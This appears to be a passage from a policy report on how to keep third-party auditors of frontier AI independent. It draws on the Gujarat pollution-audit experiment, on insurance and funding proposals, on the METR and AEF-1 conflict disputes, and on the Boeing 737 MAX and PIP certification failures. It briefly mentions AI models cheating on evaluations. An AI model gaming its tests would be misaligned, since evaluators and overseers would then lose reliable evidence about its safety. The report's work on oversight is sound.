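The best evidence on changing these incentives comes from pollution control. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report a two-year experiment they ran with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the regulator. Under the rules, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports, and no plant could keep the same audit firm for more than three years running. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000,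 so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

The sample was all 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to hire such an auditor. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a reformed system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 in the old one. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
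3. Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at plants in the old system, which showed how inaccurate its reports were. For particulates, a common air pollutant, auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors had reported 73% of plants as just under the limit (75% to 100% of it), but only 19% of the colleges' readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

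The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them. Auditors still reported 39% of the reformed plants as just under the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks. Audit firms that worked in both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the reformed rules, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest firms.

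About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found that it was, on average, 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and almost entirely at the dirtiest plants. Part of the gap comes from extremely high readings at a few plants in the old system. Capping such readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the readings were real.

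The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, probably because honest reports changed behaviour only where the owner had reason to fear the regulator's response. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. For plants less than 1.5 times over, it did so in under 10% of cases.

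Each plant got either the whole reform or none of it, so it is hard to tell which part was responsible for the results. The sample was too small to test the parts separately, and some of them would probably fail alone. Without rechecks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee or share it with the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite the rechecks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee were too low to pay for any measurements.

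There is some evidence about individual parts of the reform. Reported pollution at plants under the reformed system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. Under the old system, auditors also became more accurate when one of their clients had recently been rechecked. Neither comparison was randomised, so both are weaker evidence than the main result.

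Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300. They warn that the results might fade over a longer period, for example if the recheckers began to collude with the auditors.

### What carries over to a small market

The most useful result for AI is probably that the same firms in Gujarat behaved quite differently when the companies they audited no longer chose and paid them. Debates about evaluators' independence often focus on their character, and this result suggests that who chooses and pays them matters too. Gujarat's old system already had recertification, compulsory rotation and the threat of losing a licence, which all appear in proposals for AI auditing, but its reports were still unreliable.

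Random assignment is harder to copy. Between 34 and 42 audit firms took part in the experiment each year, and more volunteered than the reformed plants needed. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised non-profits and government institutes together had only a few hundred full-time staff. If five organisations can do a particular audit, but two have ties to the developer and one has no free staff, the evaluator is drawn from the remaining two, which the developer can easily guess. The evaluator may also expect to audit the same developer again within a few years, so *q* won't fall as far as it would among hundreds of plants.

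An AI evaluator also needs time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in fields where learning about a client is costly, as it is in financial auditing. This makes sense for AI too, though a longer assignment gives the evaluator and the company's staff more time to become friends.

Rechecks deter cheating less when an auditor writes few reports. If each plant has a one-in-five chance of a recheck, an auditor that cheats at ten plants has about an 89% chance of being rechecked on at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An AI auditor that writes one large report a year faces only a 20% chance. A regulator should therefore recheck a much larger share of AI audits, perhaps all those that support a major release.

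The recheckers in Gujarat could also measure the same chimney with the same method. AI evaluations often have no equivalent. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, depended heavily on how METR scored cheating. A second team could catch invented data or an error in the analysis, but it would struggle to prove that a lenient judgement was dishonest. Paying a bonus for accuracy would be harder still, since nobody has the true answer to compare with.

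A second team also gives more outsiders access to a developer's secrets. Often the team would only need to reanalyse the records of the original tests and repeat a small random sample of those tests, which takes fewer people and less access than a new audit.

Duflo and colleagues note that reputation gives auditors better incentives in concentrated markets, even when clients hire them. A well-known AI evaluator has a lot to lose if even one falsehood is exposed. But according to Duflo and colleagues, recent American history suggests that reputation isn't enough without oversight, even in very concentrated markets.

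### Taking the choice away from the developer

Each of the main remedies proposed for AI changes a different part of the auditor's calculation.

| Remedy | What it changes | How the pressure could return |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | A bad report no longer costs the evaluator its fee | Developers can leave or shrink a voluntary fund |
| Assignment by a public body | The developer can't replace the evaluator | Few evaluators qualify, and officials have interests too |
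| Cooling-off periods | A job at the developer is a more distant prospect | Friendships and other ties remain |
| Disclosure | Outsiders know where to look for bias | Readers see the conflict but can't remove it |
| Mandatory liability insurance | Whoever understates the risk loses money | The largest losses exceed what the insurer can pay |

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that frontier companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. On the figures they used, that is about $10 million to $50 million per large company, which they say is similar to what big American companies pay for a financial audit. An independent non-profit would run the fund. The plan also includes rotating assessors and a protected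 channel for reporting interference.

A shared fund removes a single developer's power over a single evaluator, which is most of the problem in the model. But the developers' own Frontier Model Forum would bring together the founding members and supply the first money, and if all the contributors disliked the fund's findings, they could cut their payments together. A compulsory levy would be safer. Brundage and colleagues list one among the alternatives to having the audited company pay, along with money from insurers, regulators and business customers. They recommend none of these yet because there is so little evidence on how well they work.

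A public body could also choose the evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent organisation that would both accredit and fund evaluators. The paper argues that AI safety claims rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they selected. This is a fair description of most of the market but slightly overstated, since AISI is neither a developer nor a vendor selected by one.

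Current proposals mostly let developers choose their evaluators. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* criticises OpenAI's plan because developers would hire their own auditors rather than evaluators that the government has licensed and protected from conflicts of interest. Fathom is a non-profit that promotes licensed verifiers, so it has a stake in this argument. Licensing doesn't settle who chooses the evaluator. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, the largest developers would have to use licensed verifiers but would still hire them, so a developer could pick the most lenient firm.

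Public assignment also carries risks. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials see the existing evaluators as too close to the top AI companies, and that the White House would prefer the industry to police itself. An administration with that view might assign the work to evaluators who have few ties to those companies but little relevant skill. Publishing the selection criteria and holding a lottery among qualified applicants would limit this risk.

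Cooling-off periods address the conflict of interest that arises when an evaluator hopes for a job at the company, whoever pays for the evaluation. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for moves in both directions, as well as compulsory disclosure of financial ties and standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping around for evaluators. But AI companies and safety officials told Axios that the research community has always been small and that former employees of AI companies are well suited to evaluating models. A four-year ban would exclude many of these qualified people.

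As a compromise, the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let guideline panel members with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations that tie affects. Similarly, AI evaluators could let someone who recently worked for a developer explain how the developer's systems work, while someone else writes the conclusions.

### Making someone pay for being wrong

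*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) argues for changing who loses money when a check fails. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would require AI developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would do much of the work that other proposals give to independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that governments license or designate to check AI developers.

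Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on billions of products, is often cited as a precedent for private checking. Weil notes that UL began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed honest assessments of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for UL's tests, but Weil thinks this still works because faulty products usually hurt the people who buy them, so buyers want the mark to be reliable. Much of the harm from frontier AI, however, would fall on people who never bought it. The Gujarat case supports this distinction, since having plants pay their own auditors failed there, and the pollution harmed people other than the plants' customers.

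Under Weil's plan, the government would set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers are solvent. Insurers would hire specialists, or pay outside evaluators, to judge each developer's risk. An insurer would lose money on claims if it set the premium too low and lose the client if it set it too high. Policies would run for a year and cover the whole company. A new frontier training run, or a decision to let anyone download a model, would trigger a fresh assessment. Insurers would charge more for systems that are hard to evaluate, which would give developers a financial reason to give evaluators access.

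Insurance can also help when a precaution benefits other people. In the Institute for Law and AI's example of fire insurance, a homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but gets no reward for that, while a company that insures the whole street saves money on every house. Similarly, an insurer covering several AI developers would gain if one developer's better security protected the others.

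Insurance gives developers too little reason to prevent rare, very large losses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each year a developer has a 2% chance of causing $500 million of damage and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $10 million a year from the smaller event and $100 million from the catastrophe. An insurer with $5 billion of capital can pay the smaller claim, but the catastrophe would bankrupt it. It can't lose more than its $5 billion, so the catastrophe adds only $500,000 a year to its expected costs. Before overheads, competition would push the annual premium towards $10.5 million, although the expected harm is $110 million. If the developer halved the chance of catastrophe, it would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year and save at most $250,000 on its premium.

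Weil accepts this and limits the main claim to an "insurable layer" of likelier harms. For larger harms, the essay offers several additions:

- Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones.
- Every frontier developer would pay a share if any of them caused a catastrophe, as American nuclear operators do after a reactor accident.
- The government would share the cost of extreme losses, as it does for terrorism.
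- Courts would award extra damages after near misses, in proportion to the catastrophe that nearly happened.

Sharing the losses would also give each company a reason to watch its rivals. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that developers might then set up mutual insurance, as many large American law firms have done, or agree to share safety technology. But Weil notes that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate, and a loss of that size could exceed what all the developers could pay together.

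Trout (2024) would have the government cover the uninsurable risks directly, through a compulsory programme that charges each large developer according to its risk. Leaving out private insurers would let the government shape developers' incentives itself. However, officials would then have to judge how dangerous each developer is, which Weil's plan is meant to avoid. Trout concedes that a government could not pay for an existential catastrophe either.

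Another proposal, in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, is a catastrophe bond. Investors put up money in advance, receive regular payments from the developer, and can lose their money if a defined catastrophe occurs. The developer's bankruptcy is less of a problem because the money is already in a separate account. But the bond covers only what investors put in, and its terms must define the catastrophe precisely enough to settle a dispute.

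Many insurers are trying to avoid AI risk. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, the basic problem is that insurers cannot tell which AI models their customers use or whether the controls they claim to have exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and in that time insurers learned to price the risk but not to verify how their customers managed it.

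Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before there was any history of losses, and that some already sell limited AI cover. So some insurers would plausibly sell the policies, at a cautious price. The history of cyber insurance is more troubling for the plan, because it suggests that an insurer with money at stake may raise premiums without inspecting anything.

Weil's best answer on extreme risks is that many precautions, such as protecting models from theft and containing them during tests, reduce both ordinary and catastrophic losses. This is probably true of security, but it is less clear for a danger that causes no ordinary losses first, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Insurers price risks of this kind worst. They could usefully pay for checks on the more common harms, but public money or a levy would still have to fund most of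 the other checks.

### Dependence without fees

An evaluator that refuses all payment can still have a large *V*. Brundage and colleagues observe that access to future models depends on good relations with developers, so evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that put that access at risk. Losing access could hurt a non-profit more than losing a fee if its reputation and research depend on seeing unreleased models.

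METR is the main example. It takes no funding from frontier AI companies, and Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, still answers the title's question with a flat no. Gyges wrote in September, after Amodei had named METR as a possible embedded evaluator and compared the role to that of supervisors inside banks. The essay makes four main objections:

- **Social ties.** Gyges quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also disclosed that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff. Gyges thinks that the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw.
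- **Size.** METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.
- **Money.** METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models for research. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from people who have also invested in Anthropic. It funded a RAND programme that gave METR $10 million. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.
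- **Authority.** Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, and METR's staff know this.

The last of these objections is the strongest, and it would apply to any evaluator that Anthropic invited. Size matters a lot if METR is supposed to supervise the whole company, but much less if it is checking one claim. Free use of models is partly a condition of doing the tests, though METR could publish the market value of that use so that readers can judge. The chain of donors shows a shared interest, but not that anyone tried to influence a finding.

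METR's record is some evidence that it doesn't just protect Anthropic. Its criticism of Anthropic's February risk report was awkward to publish because Anthropic controlled METR's access. However, a few critical findings can't show that METR never softened others.

Curi describes a similar dispute over METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, though critics could still ask when discussions about the seat began.

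Some people who write about auditing also have financial ties to the AI industry. Miles Brundage, first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, leads AVERI, an institute that promotes outside audits. The Decoder reports that AVERI raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies. Brundage says these donors want more accountability, which is plausible, but they may also own shares in the companies AVERI wants audited.

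### The AEF-1 standard and its critics

In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum tried to set common rules for these conflicts by publishing AEF-1, which Transluce's *Governance* page calls a standard and checklist for independent third-party evaluations. Transluce, itself an evaluator, founded and chairs the Forum, so evaluators wrote the rules for their own independence.

AEF-1 says that the company under evaluation must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. One item on the checklist is whether anyone on the evaluation team currently works for the developer or a direct competitor.

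Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher whose first post on the subject appeared in November, has made the most detailed criticisms. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the employment question misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. Scientific journals routinely ask about these, and *PNAS* goes back four years. Bak-Coleman gives three cases:

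- METR's November assessment of Anthropic included an evaluator who was talking to Anthropic about a job. The checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment.
- A METR report that evaluated OpenAI credited someone who had recently left OpenAI, and the checklist didn't show this.
- A co-author of a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o had earlier consulted for OpenAI and contributed to that model's system card.

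In the first case, the question was mainly at fault, because "No" was the correct answer to it and Bak-Coleman's evidence comes from disclosures in METR's own report. A broader question would have put the job talks in the checklist, where readers would look first. Removing the person in those talks from the judging would have been even better.

Bak-Coleman also notes that AEF-1 does not expressly prohibit a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the work. There is no public evidence of whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Unlike the usual conflict of interest, this one would favor finding OpenAI unsafe, because that would benefit a competitor. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter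 of September 2026 is stricter, saying that frontier AI companies in general should not own or govern an embedded evaluator. It doesn't say whether a minority stake counts as ownership.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 cannot deal with the hope of future access, lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and is too lenient about relatives, friends and colleagues. Specific questions about these conflicts are more useful than a general duty to disclose potential conflicts. The general duty might cover many of these cases, but an evaluator who doesn't see a friendship or a donor's shares as a conflict won't list it.

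In the November post, Bak-Coleman looks at the whole network of evaluators, in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluation groups, and staff move among all three. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the groups that assess oil companies, and applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman anticipates the objection that some donors have given their stakes to charity and former employees have sold their shares, but argues that the structure and the public's trust in it matter more than anyone's intentions.

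The Gujarat experiment partly supports this view, since it also suggests looking at how audits are structured before looking at the auditors' character. The experiment changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who rechecked their work. It did not address auditors' past jobs or friendships, so it is much better evidence against letting developers choose and pay their evaluators than against evaluators who share donors or an office.

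Network ties weaken the common safeguard of using several evaluators, because two organisations with the same main donor are not fully independent checks on each other. At least one evaluator of each major developer should therefore have separate funding and staff recruited from outside the network, even if it is less expert at first. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest, which would be quicker and cheaper.

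## When regulators hand their checks to developers or private certifiers

Gujarat's plants hired private auditors, but the regulator still sent its own inspectors and decided how to respond to violations. Some regulators go further and let the developer's own staff or a private body make the official finding that a product meets the rules. This is called delegation, and it went badly wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX and with breast implants made by the French company PIP. Both cases matter for AI because the EU uses much the same tools for high-risk AI systems.

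### Why regulators delegate and what they have to keep

Regulators delegate mainly because the people who build a complicated product understand it best. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), aviation authorities worldwide rely on manufacturers' employees for this reason. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has done so for more than 50 years. Delegation also saves money, because the agency's limited staff can cover more aircraft. It can save time too, and when the FAA reorganised its certification service in 2017, one aim was to speed up approvals.

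A regulator that delegates checks still needs some powers. It must be able to choose which checks to keep, and to take back a delegated check if a product turns out to be riskier than expected. It has to hear about every important change, including those the developer considers minor. It also needs enough skilled staff to repeat some of the delegated work, or it can't tell good findings from bad ones. These powers depend on each other, since a regulator that doesn't know a product has changed has no reason to take a check back.

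### How Boeing's staff came to do most of the checking

The FAA must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can use it. Under a programme the FAA created in 2005, some Boeing employees act on the agency's behalf while Boeing pays their salaries. The FAA meant to delegate checks on well-understood, low-risk designs and to stay directly involved in anything new or critical to safety.

The 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. In 2013, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. The delegated tasks included the plans for the flight controls and the stabiliser, the part of the aircraft that later failed, as Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reported.

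The FAA's Boeing office had 45 employees, 24 of them engineers, to oversee about 1,500 Boeing designees, or roughly 62 per engineer. It also had to do the certification work that the FAA had kept. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, found that some of the office's engineers had limited knowledge of key technical aspects of the MAX. A 2015 government audit had already found that FAA oversight of delegated work often turned up paperwork errors instead of serious safety problems.

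In a November 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the designees who responded said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The House committee's report concludes that excessive delegation eroded the FAA's oversight, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review says that the extent of delegation doesn't in itself compromise safety if the regulator is engaged enough. One party's staff wrote the House report, so its stronger language calls for some care. Both reports agree on the most important point here, that the FAA knew too little about one piece of software to judge it independently.

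### How the flight-control software changed

That software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, and MCAS compensated by automatically moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down when the aircraft was flying normally.

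In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes pilots respond within four seconds. At least four of the Boeing designees knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, which Boeing said it was not required to do.

In June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A designee agreed to the plan. Boeing had a large financial interest in avoiding extra training. Southwest Airlines had 200 firm orders, and Boeing had promised it a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous model.

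Boeing also indicated early on that MCAS would rarely activate, so the system did not get a detailed review, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). That decision was more reasonable at the time than it looks now, because Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review describes that version as relatively benign.

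On 30 March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a version of MCAS that could also act at low speeds and move the stabiliser further, to fix the way the aircraft handled near a stall. Boeing did not then re-examine what would happen if one or more parts failed. Hours after the approval, the company asked the FAA to let it remove references to MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

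Some designees raised the right concerns. One asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, a designee raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and MCAS activating repeatedly. Boeing colleagues dismissed these concerns, and the designee didn't take them to the FAA.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight triggered the MCAS flight-control software more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar failure. The crashes killed 346 people on board.

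### Where the information stopped

| Information | Who had it | Who needed it | Who could have asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test pilot took over 10 seconds to respond | Boeing engineers and at least four designees | FAA engineers judging the assumptions about pilots | The FAA, by requesting the test data behind those assumptions |
| MCAS could act at low speed and with more force | Boeing and the FAA's flight-test staff | FAA certification engineers and the staff who set pilot training | Either FAA group, by asking Boeing or their own colleagues |
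| A bad sensor might trigger MCAS repeatedly | A Boeing designee and colleagues | The FAA's Boeing office | The office, by regularly questioning designees in private |

The problem in the second row was partly within the FAA, which had some information about the changes to MCAS, but not in the offices that needed it. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) describes a government finding that Boeing failed to submit certification documents on the changes. Courthouse News reports from the same investigation that FAA staff involved in flight tests knew about the changes, while the certification engineers and those who approved pilot training said they did not. The FAA also says its own experts tested MCAS in flight. Less delegation alone would not have gotten the information to the right offices.

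The Department of Transportation OIG, the department's internal watchdog, concluded in an audit that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. Even so, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. For a new version of an old aircraft, the process focused on the parts that had changed and the areas those changes affected, and did not require an analysis of how everything on the aircraft interacted.

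Brundage and colleagues propose that AI audits expire automatically, and a similar rule would have helped with Boeing's MCAS software. If the safety assessment had lapsed when Boeing made the software more powerful, someone would have had to redo it. But a person outside the design team would still have had to decide whether the change was important.

Keeping a check in-house may not be enough either if the regulator's managers overrule its experts. The House committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled the agency's own technical experts and sided with Boeing, including on lightning protection for the 787 Dreamliner.

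### The 2020 reform and Boeing's return

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 27 December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. The FAA may not delegate its finding on a critical design feature until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will respond. The agency also approves the individual employees who act on its behalf, and the law penalises managers who interfere with their work.

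These changes address the failures well. The disclosure rule covers the redesign of MCAS, and the limit on delegation covers the 10-second test. FAA policy now also lets designees speak freely to the agency's certification officials at any time, which might have helped the designee who worried about the sensor.

People who have a right to speak can still be pressured to stay quiet. After the crashes, the Senate Commerce Committee reported that the FAA's Boeing office was still investigating undue pressure on designees. The inspector general's website still lists two of the 14 recommendations from its audit as open. One is to update the rule for new versions of old aircraft. The other is to improve the procedures of the FAA group that evaluates pilot training, which had not known enough about MCAS to judge what pilots needed to learn.

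The FAA has also let Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates, which confirm that an individual aircraft is safe to operate as it leaves the factory. It had stopped Boeing from issuing them for the MAX in 2019 and, because of production problems, for the 787 in 2022. In May 2025 it gave Boeing a three-year renewal of its general authority to do delegated work. AviationPros' *Boeing Gets Limited Delegation for 737 MAX and 787 Airworthiness Certificates* reports that from that September, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates for some aircraft in alternating weeks.

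Based on eight months of data, the FAA (2026) reported comparable production quality whether Boeing or the agency issued the certificates. It let Boeing issue them for all MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026, and said it would continue its own inspections and audits.

Having the FAA and Boeing do the checks in alternate weeks was a sensible way to decide whether to delegate them, and AI regulators could copy it. A government institute and a developer could take turns running the same safety test on successive versions of a model, and the regulator could delegate the test if the results matched. But Boeing knew which weeks were its own, and the FAA gave no figures in its announcement. The comparison also covered only whether factories built aircraft to an approved design. The MAX crashed because the approved design was dangerous, so the result is weak evidence of whether Boeing should judge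 its own designs.

The FAA still takes part in the larger decisions. In October it approved the MAX 10, the largest version. OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines* (2026) reports that the approval followed extensive safety reviews and thousands of hours of test flights. The next month, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported that Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before delivering aircraft from a new 737 production line.

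### How PIP deceived its certifier

European medical-device law delegates checks to private companies rather than to the manufacturer's staff. National authorities designate these certifiers, which EU law calls "notified bodies", and the manufacturer chooses one and pays it. A manufacturer can't sell a high-risk device in the EU without the notified body's certificate.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, to certify its silicone breast implants. The rules at the time required TÜV Rheinland to examine the implant's design file, assess PIP's quality control system, and return periodically to check that PIP was following that system. TÜV Rheinland could also make unannounced visits and test implants, but the law didn't require either.

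The design file described an approved medical-grade gel, but for years PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel it made from industrial silicone. According to the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland made eight visits between November 1998 and November 2008 and announced every one in advance. PIP's staff could so hide the unapproved material before the auditors arrived. In those ten years, TÜV Rheinland never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested.

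Either step might have exposed the fraud. A laboratory could have compared the gel in a finished implant with the gel described in the file. An auditor with the purchase records could have noticed that PIP was buying too little approved gel for the number of implants it made. Instead, French government inspectors discovered the substitution in March 2010, after reports of unusually frequent ruptures. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had the implants. A French court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013.

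PIP's deception was more deliberate than anything the investigators established about MCAS. Boeing's designees held information that the FAA could have requested, while PIP gave its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, false information. A better reporting channel would have done little to expose the deception. TÜV Rheinland needed evidence that PIP didn't control or hadn't had time to prepare.

### What the courts expected of the certifier

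Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her PIP implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice held that a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but that it had to take every step necessary to do its job if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court also held that certifiers' role is to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when a patient could claim damages. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim. French courts disagreed for years, until the Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

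The European ruling was a fair reading of a law that said a certifier "may" visit unannounced, but it leaves fraud hard to catch. Although a certifier has to investigate once it has grounds for suspicion, one that announces its visits and never tests a product is unlikely to find any.

### Stricter rules and too few certifiers

EU legislators closed this gap in the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. Certifiers must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples of the product. For the highest-risk devices, they must also check, where appropriate, that the amount of material a manufacturer bought or made matches the number of devices it produced. Almost exactly the same check could have caught PIP. The regulation also made it harder to become a certifier and required existing certifiers to apply again.

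These rules caused delays because manufacturers needed new certificates for devices already on the market, and there were too few certifiers to issue them. By October 2022, certifiers had received about 8,100 applications under the regulation and issued fewer than 2,000 certificates, according to the European Commission. Hospitals risked losing devices that worked well, only because certifiers had not had time to assess them.

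In 2023 the EU extended the deadline from May 2024 to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others, provided manufacturers met certain conditions. Some devices can therefore stay on sale under old certificates for more than seven years after the new system took effect in 2021. The stricter rules are probably still worth having, but legislators should have checked whether there were enough certifiers before setting the deadline.

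### Two failures out of an unknown number

The MAX and PIP cases are good evidence of how delegation can fail, but not of how often it does. In both, investigators could identify who had a particular fact and who had the authority to ask for it. The investigations began because the products had hurt people, and nobody has examined the delegated checks that went well as closely.

The cases don't show how delegation usually turns out, but aviation gives some idea. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines had one passenger death while operating more than 10 million flights a year. That record suggests that delegation doesn't usually produce dangerous aircraft. It doesn't prove that delegation is safe, because good pilots and maintenance also prevent crashes, and the record excludes both 737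 MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines.

A fair estimate of the effect of delegation would require comparing similar products, some checked by the regulator and some by a delegate. The alternating weeks at Boeing came closest to this, but only for one narrow task. The two cases also cannot show that a regulator would have done better by doing all the work itself, since it might have had to rush the checks or been unable to find the staff.

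### Self-assessment and certifiers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act adapts the system of notified bodies to "high-risk" AI. This is mostly AI used for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring or credit scoring, and AI that is part of a product that already needs outside certification, such as many medical devices. The Commission enforces separate rules for general-purpose models, including frontier models.

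Before selling a high-risk system, the developer needs a "conformity assessment", a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For most of the sensitive purposes, developers carry out the assessment themselves.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| AI for hiring, education, credit scoring and most other listed purposes | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
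| Biometric systems that fully follow the EU's official technical standards | The developer or a notified body, as the developer chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Other high-risk biometric systems | A notified body, or a public authority for uses such as policing | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as medical devices | Usually a notified body, under the product's own law | 2 August 2028 |

Negotiators for the European Parliament and national governments agreed on these dates in May 2026. The Act originally set August 2026 for the listed purposes and August 2027 for AI in products. The Commission had proposed the delay because the technical standards were late and many countries had not yet set up the necessary authorities. The medical-device rules had similar problems, but this time the EU moved the deadline before a long queue for certificates had built up.

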